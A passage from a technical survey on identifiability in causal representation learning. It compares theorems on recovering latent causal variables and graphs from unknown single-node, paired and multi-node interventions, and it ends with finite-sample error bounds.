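Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that both the graph and the intervention targets are unknown. For two latent variables, the learner has a dataset known to be observational and two more, A and B, each from a perfect intervention on a different variable. The learner does not know whether one variable causes the other or, if so, which dataset comes from intervening on the cause. They prove that the data still determine the graph, and both variables up to order and scale, if two extra conditions hold. One is faithfulness, which here means that variables joined by an arrow are statistically dependent. The other is a genericity condition, which excludes coincidences between the mechanisms.

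Suppose Z₁ causes Z₂, A changes the cause, and B changes the effect. In one possible rival model, A also changes the cause, ẑ₁, and B the effect, ẑ₂. The targets then match, so the proof for known targets applies almost unchanged and shows that each of the rival's variables is a function of one true variable. The graphs must then match too, because a rival without an arrow would have independent variables, whereas Z₁ and Z₂ are dependent.

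The difficult rival has the same graph but misaligned targets, so that A changes its effect and B its cause. Comparing each dataset with the observational one now gives

- for A: p̃₁(z₁)/p₁(z₁) = q̃₂(ẑ₂)/q₂(ẑ₂ | ẑ₁), and
- for B: p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁) = q̃₁(ẑ₁)/q₁(ẑ₁).

In the aligned case, a ratio in only Z₁ equalled a ratio in only ẑ₁, so a derivative had to vanish. Here each equation has one variable on one side and two on the other, so no derivative has to vanish, and the rival's variables could be complicated mixtures of the true ones.

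The equation for B still leads to a contradiction in most cases. In the misaligned rival model, the left side of this equation, r, depends only on ẑ₁, whose distribution is the same in dataset A as in the observational data. The distribution of r must therefore be the same in both datasets. In the true model, however, r depends on both Z₁ and Z₂, and A changes the distribution of Z₁. Unless the effects of that change happen to cancel, the distribution of r also changes, and the rival cannot fit.

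### How much of a coincidence the condition excludes

The genericity condition requires that this cancellation does not occur. Formally, there must be a continuous function φ whose average differs between the two datasets:

E₀[φ(r)] ≠ E_A[φ(r)], where r = p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁).

The average of r is 1 in both datasets, so a linear φ cannot reveal a difference between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that some nonlinear φ, such as the square, should do so whenever the four mechanisms are chosen without regard to each other.

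The following example violates the condition. Let Z₁ have mean 1, let Z₂ be Z₁ plus noise with mean 0, and let all variances be 1. Dataset A moves the mean of Z₁ from 1 to −1, and dataset B gives Z₂ a new Gaussian distribution with mean exactly 0 and variance 1. Flipping the signs of both variables turns the observational data into dataset A and leaves r unchanged, so r has the same distribution in both. The condition therefore fails and the theorem gives no guarantee, although this alone does not prove that a rival exists. If dataset B instead gives Z₂ a mean of 0.1, the average of log r differs by 0.2 between the observational data and dataset A, so the condition holds.

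Exact violations are therefore rare among randomly chosen mechanisms, but experimenters do not choose mechanisms at random. A natural design pushes one quantity equally far to either side of a midpoint and centres the other on the same midpoint, which comes close to the example. With finite data, a near violation may be as troublesome as an exact one, because the learner has to detect a very small difference.

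The theorem's version of interventional discrepancy also requires the slopes to differ everywhere, while Liang and colleagues require this only almost everywhere. Taken literally, the stricter condition excludes every linear Gaussian model in which Z₁ influences Z₂. If the intervention on Z₂ changes its variance, the two slopes coincide at one value of Z₂ for each value of Z₁. If it doesn't, they coincide wherever the mean of Z₂ predicted from Z₁ equals the new mean. In the aligned case, the weaker condition would be enough, because a continuous derivative that is zero almost everywhere is zero everywhere.

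### More variables, and interventions in pairs

With d variables and one intervention on each, there are d! ways to assign the environments to positions in a rival model's causal order. Only one assignment is aligned, which leaves d! − 1 misaligned ones: 1 for two variables, 5 for three, 23 for four, and more than 3.6 million for ten. A proof along the same lines would have to rule out each of them, with conditions that involve several mechanisms at once.

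Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that one perfect intervention per variable is enough for any number of variables, under suitable genericity conditions. They described the main obstacle as combinatorial. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) still uses two interventions per variable when neither the mixing nor the mechanisms have a fixed form.

Their own theorem for more than two variables also uses two. The environments come in known pairs. Both members of a pair are perfect interventions on the same variable but give it different distributions, and every variable is the target of at least one pair. The learner does not know which variable that is. Comparing the two members of a pair that targets Zᵢ gives

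pᵃ(zᵢ)/pᵇ(zᵢ) = qᵃ(ẑₖ)/qᵇ(ẑₖ),

where a and b are the two interventions and ẑₖ is whatever variable the rival takes to be the target. Both sides involve a single variable, because both interventions cut the target off from its causes. As in the aligned case, differentiating with respect to any other true variable shows that ẑₖ depends on Zᵢ alone. It doesn't matter which position the rival gives the target, so the d! − 1 misalignments never arise and the genericity condition is unnecessary.

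The graph follows from faithfulness. Suppose the true graph has an arrow from Zᵢ to Zⱼ but the rival's graph does not. In an environment with a perfect intervention on Zᵢ, the rival's versions of Zᵢ and Zⱼ are then independent given the direct causes of its version of Zⱼ. Each of the rival's variables is a rescaled true variable, so the same independence must hold between Zᵢ and Zⱼ. Faithfulness rules this out because the true graph has the arrow.

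The theorem needs no observational environment, but it needs 2d environments instead of d + 1, so 20 instead of 11 for ten variables. The ratio of the two distributions in a pair must also always rise or always fall, as it does for two Gaussians with equal variances and different means. The guarantee is weaker if the paired interventions are soft. According to the comparison in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) recover the full graph in that case, but each learned variable may mix the true one with its surrounding parents.

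### What "unknown targets" leaves unknown

The title of the paper by von Kügelgen and colleagues refers to unknown interventions, but in the paired theorem the learner knows which environments share a target. This amounts to knowing the targets up to the names of the variables, by the proposition of Ng and colleagues. The learner still does not know each variable's position in the causal graph.

In the theorem for two variables, the learner can likewise name each variable after the dataset that targets it, so no rival model can misalign the targets. The rival that seemed to swap them instead reverses the arrow, so that the target of dataset B causes the target of dataset A. The genericity condition is therefore needed to determine the arrow's direction.

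This explains why the theorem of Liang and colleagues needs no genericity condition. Their learner knows the graph, or at least the causal order, and where each target sits in it. With one perfect intervention per variable and unrestricted mixing, knowing the targets helps only because it links each environment to a position in the order. Target names that give no information about the order, such as "gene programme 1" and "gene programme 2", would not replace the genericity condition.

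An experimenter may be able to supply the order without a list of causes. For example, if one drug acts on a receptor and another acts on a process that the receptor is known to trigger, the receptor comes first, even if nobody knows which other processes lie between the two targets.

### Choosing graph and targets by likelihood

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest applying their theorem directly by fitting a separate model for every combination of graph and targets, then keeping the one that assigns the highest likelihood to held-out data.

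They tried this on 50 randomly generated processes, each with two latent variables, an arrow from the first to the second, and two observed variables. The mixing was a three-layer neural network. Each process provided one observational dataset and one dataset from a perfect intervention on each latent variable. For every process, they trained one normalizing flow with the correct graph and targets, one with the wrong graph, one with misaligned targets, and one with both errors.

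In most of the 50 cases, the correct model had the highest likelihood on the held-out data. It was also the only model whose latent variables closely matched the true ones, with correlation scores near 1. Choosing the wrong graph or targets therefore also means recovering the latent variables poorly, and selecting the model with the highest likelihood would have led to this error in the remaining cases.

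This experiment used linear Gaussian mechanisms, for which the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues already guarantees identifiability with hidden targets. The result therefore provides little evidence about the wider class that the newer theorem covers. A second experiment used three latent variables with nonlinear mechanisms, a known causal order and only one intervention per variable, fewer than the paired theorem requires. Likelihood still generally identified the correct targets, and the learned variables approximately matched the true ones. This agrees with the conjecture for the models tested, but simulations cannot rule out alternative solutions that training did not find.

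The search soon becomes too large as the number of variables, d, grows. If the variables are numbered in causal order, there are 2^(d(d−1)/2) possible graphs and d! ways to assign the targets. This gives 4 models for two variables, 48 for three and 122,880 for five, and each requires training a neural network. Knowing the targets' places in the order removes the factor d!, which is 120 for five variables. It can also remove the search over graphs, because the learner can still recover the variables when the graph has extra arrows.

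### Matching environments through scores

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* measures how the score changes between environments instead of searching over graphs. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, s(z) = ∇ log p(z), and contains one slope for each latent variable. An intervention on Zᵢ can change only the slopes for Zᵢ and its direct causes, because no other variables appear in the mechanism of Zᵢ. Between two perfect interventions on Zᵢ, only the slope for Zᵢ differs.

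The learner cannot observe the latent scores, but it can estimate the scores of the observed data in each environment. For any candidate encoder and decoder, differences between the two kinds of score are related by

latent score difference = Jᵀ × observed score difference,

where J is the matrix of the decoder's partial derivatives. The learner thus estimates the observed scores once and can then test any encoder without estimating anything again. With d known pairs of environments, it looks for an encoder under which each pair changes a single slope. Every such encoder recovers the latent variables up to order and scale. The graph comes from a comparison with the observational data, in which the slopes that change along with the target's own slope belong to its direct causes.

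This gives the same result as the paired theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues without assuming faithfulness, provided there are observational data. If there are none, assuming a weak form of faithfulness is enough.

The more surprising result concerns environments whose pairing is unknown. The learner has two sets of d environments, and each set contains one perfect intervention on every variable, but the learner does not know which environment in the second set matches which in the first. The algorithm tries every matching and looks for an encoder that satisfies three requirements:

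- Each matched pair of environments changes only one slope.
- Both sets of environments give every variable the same direct causes.
- No two variables are direct causes of each other.

The paper proves that no encoder satisfies all three conditions if the matching is wrong, and that the true encoder satisfies them if the matching is right. A learner can therefore recover the matching from the data. Knowing it in advance doesn't improve accuracy, but it avoids solving up to d! optimisation problems.

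Even this learner has some information about the targets, since it knows that each environment changes one variable and that the two sets each cover every variable exactly once. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can optimise exactly over all invertible encoders. In practice, it has to choose a family of functions, such as neural networks, and training may stop at a suboptimal encoder.

### One intervention again, if the mixing is linear

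Linear mixing removes the need for a second intervention on each variable, even with arbitrary mechanisms. Under linear mixing, the matrix J is the same at every point, so the learner can compare score differences across environments with different targets. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* proves that observational data and one perfect intervention per variable determine the graph and the latent variables up to order and scale. The interventions must affect the slopes of a target and each of its causes in linearly independent ways. This always holds if each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

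The algorithm finds the causal order from the bottom up. Suppose Z₄ has no effects. Only the environment that targets Z₄ changes the slope for Z₄, which is the same in all the others. When the learner sets that environment aside, the number of independent directions in which the remaining score differences vary falls from d to d − 1. If the learner instead sets aside an environment whose target has effects, the number stays at d. The learner can therefore recognise an environment whose target has no effects, place that target last in the order, and repeat the test on the rest.

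For zero-mean Gaussian variables, the score is −Θz, where Θ is the precision matrix, so a score difference contains the same information as the differences between precision matrices that Squires and colleagues use. Their algorithm builds the order from the top down, but both methods rely on ranks, and neither requires known targets.

Nonlinear mechanisms help even when the interventions are soft. In a linear Gaussian model, the score difference for one intervention varies in at most two independent directions, however many causes the target has. This is why different sets of arrows can produce the same data. With sufficiently nonlinear mechanisms, such as suitable two-layer neural networks, the score difference varies in as many directions as the target has causes, plus one. The paper proves that one soft intervention per variable then determines the full graph, and that each learned variable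 mixes the true one at most with its surrounding parents.

A broader framework by Yao and colleagues (2024) covers both interventions and before-and-after pairs of observations. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* describes the framework as treating such methods as ways to align a representation with known symmetries of the data, using what stays invariant. In these terms, the two environments of a known pair share every mechanism except one, and the coupling label identifies which datasets form such a pair. The result for unknown pairings shows that a learner can sometimes identify the pairs without this label by testing which datasets could agree in this way.

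### The price of each missing piece

The table compares results for perfect single-node interventions. The last column lists conditions beyond invertible, smooth mixing and interventions that change their targets enough.

| Result | Knowledge of the targets | Interventions | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All targets and their places in a known graph | d | Observational data |
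| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | One environment per variable | 2 | Observational data, faithfulness, genericity |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Which environments form pairs | 2d | Faithfulness |
| *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, coupled | Which environments form pairs | 2d | Observational data or weak faithfulness |
| *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, uncoupled | Two sets that each cover every variable once | 2d | Observational data |
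| *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, linear mixing | One environment per variable | d | Observational data, linear mixing |

With more than two variables and unrestricted mixing, knowing the targets' positions in the causal order halves the number of interventions the theorems require. This reduction may reflect the limits of the proofs rather than of the data. If the conjecture of von Kügelgen and colleagues is correct, d interventions are also enough without knowing the order, and knowing it only removes the need for the genericity conditions, as it already does for two variables.

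Under linear mixing, or with linear Gaussian latent variables, the learner can work out the intervention targets from the data, so being told them only adds names for the latent variables. Those names still matter to someone who wants to act on a particular variable.

All of these results rely on knowing that the environments together cover the variables. Liang and colleagues reach a negative result for learners who must allow for every assignment of targets because those learners lack this knowledge. Some assignments leave two variables without any intervention, and the data may then fit a rival model that mixes those two, however many datasets there are. A learner who cannot rule out such assignments cannot be sure of having the right variables.

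## Unlabeled environments that change several variables at once

The theorems for arbitrary mixing all assume that each environment changes the mechanism of exactly one latent variable. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) points out that experimenters who do not yet know the latent variables have no clear way to act on only one. Even a targeted action often has side effects. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, gene perturbations disturb genes other than the intended one, and interventions in robotics are likely to affect several causal variables together.

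### Why the rank argument breaks

Under linear mixing, a single-node intervention changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank 1 if the target has no causes, and usually of rank 2 if it has some. When an environment has several targets, their changes add up. In the two-variable example from the section on linear mixing, suppose that one environment combines both interventions, cutting the variance of the cause to 1/4 and giving the effect a variance of 1 regardless of the cause. The precision matrix then changes by

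[3, 3; 3, 3] + [−2, −2.5; −2.5, −3] = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0].

The first matrix alone would identify the cause, because all its rows are multiples of (1, 1). The sum has rank 2, so it no longer identifies that direction.

### Holding several variables fixed

Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, avoid the problem by using do-interventions. A fixed variable has no variance, and under linear mixing this leaves a clear trace in the data. Their example has three latent variables,

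Z₁ = η₁, Z₂ = Z₁ + η₂, Z₃ = Z₁ + Z₂ + η₃,

and three environments, each of which fixes a different pair of them. In every environment, only one true variable still varies. Now consider a rival representation with the coordinates Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃, Z₁ − Z₂ + Z₃ and Z₁ + Z₂ − Z₃. Each coordinate contains all three variables, so all three coordinates vary in every environment.

The learner looks for the linear transformation of the data that leaves the fewest varying coordinates on average across environments. This recovers the true variables because mixing them raises that average, provided that for every ordered pair of variables, some environment fixes the first and leaves the second free. Since the transformation is invertible, each learned coordinate can be paired with a different true variable that it contains. The coordinate varies whenever that variable does. If it also contains a second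 variable, it varies in any environment that fixes the first but leaves the second free.

A set of environments is strongly separating if, for any two variables, some environment fixes the first but not the second, and another fixes the second but not the first. One do-intervention on each variable is enough, but environments that fix several variables at once can meet the condition in smaller numbers. Bing and colleagues give the number of environments as 2⌈log₂ d⌉ for d latent variables. That is 8 for ten variables, although a design described below needs only 5.

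The theorem recovers the latent variables up to permutation and scaling, for any causal mechanisms and without observational data. It does not address the graph, but once the variables are recovered, finding the arrows is an ordinary causal discovery problem.

### When every equation changes

Jin and Syrgkanis allow any number of mechanisms to change in each environment and require the environments to share only a graph and a mixing function. But they assume that the causal equations and the mixing are linear, that at most one noise term is Gaussian, and that no two noise terms have the same distribution.

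As in the section on linear mixing, let rᵢ be the vector that computes the i-th noise term from the observed variables. The precision matrix contains only the sum of the terms rᵢrᵢᵀ, but when the noise is non-Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover each rᵢ separately. The learner then matches these vectors across environments by the distributions of their noise terms, so different noise terms must have different distributions.

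The versions of rᵢ span a space Wᵢ. Each version combines hᵢ with the rows of the direct causes of Zᵢ. As in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the equation of a variable with m direct causes must take m + 1 linearly independent forms, so Wᵢ has dimension m + 1. If Z₁ causes Z₂ and both cause Z₃, then W₁, W₂ and W₃ have dimensions 1, 2 and 3. Because W₁ has dimension 1, Z₁ has no causes. Projecting out W₁ lowers the dimension of W₃ to 2, and projecting out W₂ as well lowers it to 1. Each drop indicates a direct cause of Z₃. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, W₃ has dimension 2, and projecting out W₁ does not lower it because Z₁ is not a direct cause of Z₃.

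The same spaces show how far the learner can recover the variables. The row hᵢ lies in Wᵢ and in Wⱼ for every child Zⱼ of Zᵢ. The intersection of these spaces contains hᵢ and the rows of the surrounding parents of Zᵢ. In the chain, W₂ and W₃ have only h₂ in common, so the learner recovers Z₂ exactly. But Z₃ has no children, so there are no other spaces to intersect with W₃, and the learned version of Z₃ may contain Z₂.

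### Why surrounding parents stay mixed in

Better methods cannot remove this ambiguity, because the substitution that soft interventions failed to rule out for two variables also works in larger graphs. Suppose Zⱼ is a surrounding parent of Zᵢ, and replace Zᵢ with

Z′ᵢ = Zᵢ + cZⱼ.

If Zⱼ is a cause of Zᵢ and of every child of Zᵢ, we can replace Zᵢ with Z′ᵢ = Zᵢ + cZⱼ without adding arrows to the graph. The equation for Z′ᵢ requires no new causes, because Zⱼ is already a cause of Zᵢ. The children of Zᵢ now depend on Z′ᵢ − cZⱼ, but Zⱼ is already one of their causes. The new model therefore has the same graph as the old one for almost any c, and it fits every environment in which the mechanisms change but no arrows disappear. If Zⱼ were not a cause of some child of Zᵢ, the substitution would add an arrow from Zⱼ to that child.

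Jin and Syrgkanis prove that such a rival exists for every model that satisfies their conditions. They prove the same for arbitrary mechanisms and smooth mixing, even when each environment is a soft intervention on one variable and the learner knows which environments share a target. Target labels therefore do not remove the ambiguity, but a perfect intervention on Zᵢ does, as in the two-variable case.

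Under linear equations, changing every variable at once can also require fewer environments than changing one at a time. A single-node intervention gives one equation a new form, whereas a general environment can give every equation a new form. With ten variables and every possible arrow, the equations have 45 direct causes in total, and ten general environments can provide enough forms of every equation. In the worst case, the number of single-node soft interventions must grow in proportion to the square of the number of variables.

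Jin and Syrgkanis tested their algorithm on random models with five, eight and ten latent variables. It recovered about 80 percent of the graphs exactly. The median error in the variables was below 1 percent, not counting mixing with surrounding parents. Counting that mixing, the error for variables with surrounding parents was usually much larger, as the theorem predicts. The results depended strongly on the threshold for treating a small singular value as zero.

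### Adding and subtracting environments

*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* also requires linear mixing but allows nonlinear mechanisms. It uses the fact that the changes from several targets add up. In the two-variable example, a learner who also has the intervention on the effect alone can subtract its change from the combined one:

[1, 0.5; 0.5, 0] − [−2, −2.5; −2.5, −3] = [3, 3; 3, 3].

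The result has rank 1 and again reveals the cause. This works even if every environment has several targets. Suppose the first environment targets Z₁ and Z₂, the second targets Z₂ and Z₃, and the third targets Z₁ and Z₃. Adding the changes from the first and third environments and subtracting the change from the second leaves twice the change that an intervention on Z₁ alone would produce. For mechanisms that are not linear and Gaussian, the paper applies the same arithmetic to score differences.

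The targets of each environment can be written as a list of d zeros and ones. If d of these lists are linearly independent, the environments can be combined to isolate each variable. This requires d + 1 datasets, including the observational one, which is as many as single-node interventions require.

The combination that isolates a variable is unknown, so the algorithm tries different whole-number weights until the combined score difference varies in only one direction. It then projects out that direction and repeats the search. With eight latent variables, the weights can range from −32 to 32, which allows about 300 trillion combinations in the worst case.

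The arithmetic relies on the strong assumption that every environment targeting Zᵢ changes the mechanism of Zᵢ to the same new mechanism. If two drugs disturb the same cellular process in different ways, for example, the changes no longer cancel.

Soft interventions determine only which variables are ancestors of which, and each learned variable may still be mixed with its ancestors. If the causal equations have additive noise, perfect interventions determine the variables up to permutation and scaling. The algorithm fits the best linear prediction of each learned variable from its ancestors and subtracts it. It looks for an environment where the remainder is independent of the ancestors and the prediction differs from the one fitted to observational data. In that environment, the intervention cut the variable off from its causes, so the remainder gives the variable itself. Recovering the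 graph also requires a form of faithfulness.

The simulations used linear Gaussian models and 100,000 samples per environment. With perfect interventions on four latent variables, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.98 and the estimated graphs had fewer than one error on average. With eight variables, the coefficient fell to 0.87–0.88 and the estimated graphs had 9.0–9.7 errors, while the true graphs had 14 arrows on average.

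### How third derivatives reveal direction

Ng and colleagues drop linear mixing. Their mixing function can be any smooth invertible map, and the environments can combine soft and perfect interventions on any number of variables. The learner receives no information about targets. Instead, each causal equation must have additive Gaussian noise,

Zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Zᵢ) + εᵢ,

where fᵢ and the distribution of εᵢ may differ between environments.

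The proof starts from an earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which recovers the Markov network of the latent variables. This is an undirected graph that links two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. In a causal model it normally links every cause to its effects and also links any two causes of the same effect. Two variables have no link exactly when

∂² log p(z)/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0.

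Second derivatives cannot show the direction of an arrow because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Third derivatives can show it under Gaussian noise. Take Z₂ = f(Z₁) + ε₂, with all noise variances equal to 1. Up to a constant,

log p(z) = −½z₁² − ½(z₂ − f(z₁))².

Differentiating twice with respect to the effect, z₂, gives −1 everywhere, so all further derivatives are zero. Differentiating twice with respect to the cause, z₁, gives

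−1 − f′(z₁)² + (z₂ − f(z₁)) f″(z₁).

For f(z₁) = z₁², this second derivative equals −1 − 6z₁² + 2z₂, which changes with both variables. The third derivatives are therefore zero for a variable without effects, but generally not for a variable with effects. If f is linear, both second derivatives are constant and this difference disappears, so the theorem excludes models in which every equation is linear in every environment.

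The algorithm looks for the model with the fewest links that fits all the data. It then finds a variable that has no effects, whose neighbours in the Markov network are its direct causes. The algorithm points the links from these causes to the variable, sets the variable aside and repeats the search among the rest. This recovers the whole graph, and each learned variable combines the true variable with, at most, its surrounding parents. If Z₁ and Z₃ both cause Z₂, the earlier theorem yields only an undirected triangle and allows every learned variable to depend on all three. The new theorem recovers the arrows and isolates Z₁ and Z₃, but the learned Z₂ may still depend on both.

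This argument requires Gaussian noise, because with other noise distributions the third derivatives of a variable without effects need not be zero. Ng and colleagues do let the size of the noise depend on the causes, using a weaker version of the same property.

### Counting sufficient changes

The learner cannot differentiate the latent density directly, because it does not know the latent variables. It can only compare the environments under a candidate model. Suppose a rival's variables ẑₖ and ẑₗ have no link in its Markov network. The second derivative of the rival's log density with respect to these two variables is then zero in every environment. Expressed in terms of the true density, this gives one equation per environment, with three kinds of terms:

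- the first derivative for each latent variable, times an unknown factor,
- the second derivative for each latent variable, times (∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ), and
- the mixed second derivative for each link, times another unknown factor.

The factors depend on how the rival variables relate to the true ones, and this relation is the same in every environment. If the derivatives change in enough linearly independent ways, all the factors must be zero. Because the factors in the second kind of term are then zero, no true variable depends on both ẑₖ and ẑₗ.

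This is the first of two sufficient-change conditions. It requires an environment for each of the 2d + L factors, where L is the number of links, and one more as a reference. Ten latent variables and 15 links therefore require 20 + 15 + 1 = 36 environments. The second condition, which also covers third derivatives, raises the requirement to at least

3d + 3L + T − 2S + 1,

where T is the number of triangles in the Markov network and S the number of variables without effects. In the example, this is 76 plus one for each triangle and minus two for each variable without effects.

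Ng and colleagues argue that the conditions almost always hold if the causal functions are neural networks whose weights, along with the noise variances, are drawn at random for each environment. In their experiments, which used only three latent variables, plots of the learned variables against the true ones showed the expected pattern. This is weak evidence that third derivatives can be estimated well in larger systems.

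### Ten variables in five environments

Lee and colleagues recover the latent variables, the graph, the mixing and the targets from far fewer environments, about log d. The causal equations and the mixing must be linear, but the noise can have any distribution with a finite variance. They use do-interventions on several variables at once, which remove all arrows into the targets and set the targets' noise to zero. The environments must be strongly separating.

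Ten latent variables need only five such environments. Assign each variable a different pair of environments and fix it in both. There are exactly ten pairs:

| Environment | Variables it fixes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, Z₄ |
| 2 | Z₁, Z₅, Z₆, Z₇ |
| 3 | Z₂, Z₅, Z₈, Z₉ |
| 4 | Z₃, Z₆, Z₈, Z₁₀ |
| 5 | Z₄, Z₇, Z₉, Z₁₀ |

Any two variables have different pairs of environments, so each is fixed in some environment where the other is not. This makes the design strongly separating. For example, environment 2 fixes Z₁ but not Z₂, and environment 3 fixes Z₂ but not Z₁. Four environments would not be enough, because they allow at most six sets of environments in which no set contains another.

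The learner can reconstruct this table without seeing it. Let bⱼ be the column of the mixing matrix for Zⱼ. In each environment, the observations vary only along the columns of the free variables, so the covariance matrix has rank 6 in all five environments. Any two environments share three free variables, and any three share only one. For example, environments 1, 2 and 3 share only the direction b₁₀. Each of the ten possible triples thus gives one column of the mixing matrix, and the environments in that triple are the ones where the column's variable is free.

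The arrows require two further datasets. Both are observational and share the same arrow strengths, but the noise variances differ between them. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the recovered latent variables, the learner solves

Σ₁t = λΣ₂t.

Each solution t contains the coefficients of one noise term, up to scale, and its zeros show which arrows are missing. The value λ is the ratio of that term's variances in the two datasets. No two of the ten ratios can be equal, because combinations of their solutions would then also be solutions. Lee and colleagues note that earlier work applied a similar condition to single-cell measurements.

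The example thus needs seven datasets, five with interventions and two without. The model as written provides both noise scales in every environment, which gives twelve datasets, but the proof needs the second scale only in the observational environment. Single-node perfect interventions would require eleven datasets, ten with interventions and one observational. The advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten environments can separate up to 252 variables, whereas single-node interventions would need 252 environments.

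### Why fewer than d interventions can be enough

This result is consistent with the lower bound of d interventions from the section on linear mixing. That bound holds because fewer than d single-node interventions leave at least one variable untargeted, but a single multi-node environment can target many variables at once.

Even when the interventions reach every variable, the learner must still separate the variables from each other. Do-interventions make this easy under linear mixing because each one removes whole directions from the data. Perfect interventions that leave their targets random remove no directions, and *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* proves that, for these interventions, strongly separating environments alone do not guarantee identifiability. The proof is the two-variable counterexample from the section on linear mixing, which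 uses a strongly separating design without observational data. The paper's identifiability theorem uses observational data and d independent target sets. The paper does not establish which conditions are necessary, so it remains open whether fewer environments could be enough when observational data are available.

The saving therefore depends on interventions that remove all variation in their targets. Lee and colleagues suggest experiments that use CRISPR to perturb several genes at once. But if a perturbation only weakens its targets, some variation remains, the covariance matrix keeps its full rank, and the theorem no longer applies. Do-interventions also lose their advantage under nonlinear mixing. Buchholz and colleagues showed that they can then leave whole regions of the latent space unconstrained.

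The table compares the results, counting every dataset that a theorem needs, including observational ones. "Order and scale" refers to the latent variables.

| Result | Main assumptions | Datasets | For d = 10 | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear equations and mixing; single-node perfect interventions | d + 1 | 11 | Order and scale |
| Bing and colleagues | Any mechanisms, linear mixing; strongly separating do-interventions | About log d | 5 | Order and scale; theorem does not cover the graph |
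| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear equations and mixing, non-Gaussian noise; varied equations | d | 10 | Mixing with surrounding parents |
| *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, soft | Any mechanisms, linear mixing; independent target sets | d + 1 | 11 | Mixing with ancestors; non-ancestral arrows only are ruled out |
| The same paper, perfect | Additive noise, linear mixing; independent target sets | d + 1 | 11 | Order and scale |
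| Ng and colleagues | Additive Gaussian noise, smooth mixing; sufficient changes | 3d + 3L + T − 2S + 1 | 36 for the first condition, 76 + T − 2S for both (L = 15) | Mixing with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear equations and mixing; strongly separating do-interventions, two noise scales | About log d | 7 | Order and scale |

### What an unlabeled shift must still satisfy

All of these theorems restrict how the environments can differ. The mixing function must stay the same, so a new camera or measuring device can invalidate the comparison. The causal order must also stay the same. Jin and Syrgkanis mention evidence from single-cell genomics that an intervention can sometimes reverse a causal arrow, which their theorem does not allow. If a variable has causes but no effects, its mechanism must change in at least one environment, as is also required for single-node interventions.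 The changes must also be varied enough, and each theorem defines what that means.

How much of this the learner can check depends on the theorem. With linear mixing and enough data, the learner can check nearly all of it for the five-environment design. A drop in rank shows that an environment has suppressed some variation. The dimensions that the environments share determine how many variables have each pattern of being fixed or free across environments, so the learner would notice if the design failed to separate two variables. The values of λ show whether the noise ratios differ.

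It is harder to verify that the target sets are independent. If every intervention on a variable has the same effect, the number of linearly independent score differences equals the number of independent target sets. But if the effects can differ, d interventions on a single variable can also produce d linearly independent score differences, even though they leave every other mechanism unchanged.

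For the general environments of Jin and Syrgkanis, a model that violates the condition can look exactly like a simpler one that satisfies it. Suppose that Z₁ causes Z₂ and both cause Z₃, but that the equation for Z₃ takes only two forms:

Z₃ = Z₁ + Z₂ + ε₃ and Z₃ = 2Z₁ + 3Z₂ + ε₃.

The theorem requires three forms because Z₃ has two causes. Now define Z′₂ = Z₁ + 2Z₂ and Z′₃ = Z₃ + Z₂. The two equations become

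Z′₃ = Z′₂ + ε₃ and Z′₃ = 2Z′₂ + ε₃.

In the new variables, the graph is the chain Z₁ → Z′₂ → Z′₃, and two forms are enough for a variable with one cause. If the equation for Z₂ also varies, the chain satisfies every condition of the theorem and fits all the data. The learner would return the wrong graph with no sign of a problem, however many samples it had. Ruling this out requires outside knowledge of how the environments arose, for example that the two arrows into Z₃ vary independently.

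## Finite samples and tests on real systems

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't show how close a learner can get to the true model with 10,000 images. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* separates identifiability from achievability, which is whether an algorithm can find the true model, because a proof can rule out every other model without providing a way to find the right one. Estimation theory covers how fast the algorithm's errors shrink as the number of samples grows.

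In the two-variable example from the section on linear mixing, an intervention on the cause changes the precision matrix by [3, 3; 3, 3], which has rank 1. With a finite sample, the learner might instead estimate [3.1, 2.9; 2.9, 3], which has rank 2 because its smaller eigenvalue is about 0.15. The learner then has to decide whether 0.15 is sampling error or a sign that the target has a cause.

### Error rates under linear mixing

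Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024) gave the first sample-complexity results for interventional data in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. They allow any smooth mechanisms and assume one soft intervention per latent variable, with unknown targets. The learner estimates how the score, the gradient of the log density, differs between each interventional environment and the observational one. It then counts the independent directions in which these differences vary, ignoring directions whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold.

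With N samples per environment, the learner finds all ancestor relations with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ c₁ (d log(8d/δ))⁴.

It recovers every latent variable, up to mixing with its direct causes and an error of at most ε, if

N ≥ c₂ ((√d/ε) log(8d/δ))⁴.

Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Greater confidence requires a smaller increase. For example, with ten latent variables, cutting the probability of failure from 5 to 1 percent roughly doubles the bound on the number of samples.

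The factors c₁ and c₂ depend on the model and may matter more than the rest of the formula. They depend partly on η*, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of any sum of score-difference matrices over a set of environments. The threshold has to lie below η*, and the bounds grow with the fourth power of 1/η*. Acartürk and colleagues computed η* for random linear Gaussian models with three, five and ten latent variables. They found that it shrinks exponentially as latent variables are added, but that the number of observed variables doesn't affect it. If each additional latent variable halved η*, going from five to ten would multiply the bound by 16⁵, or about a million.

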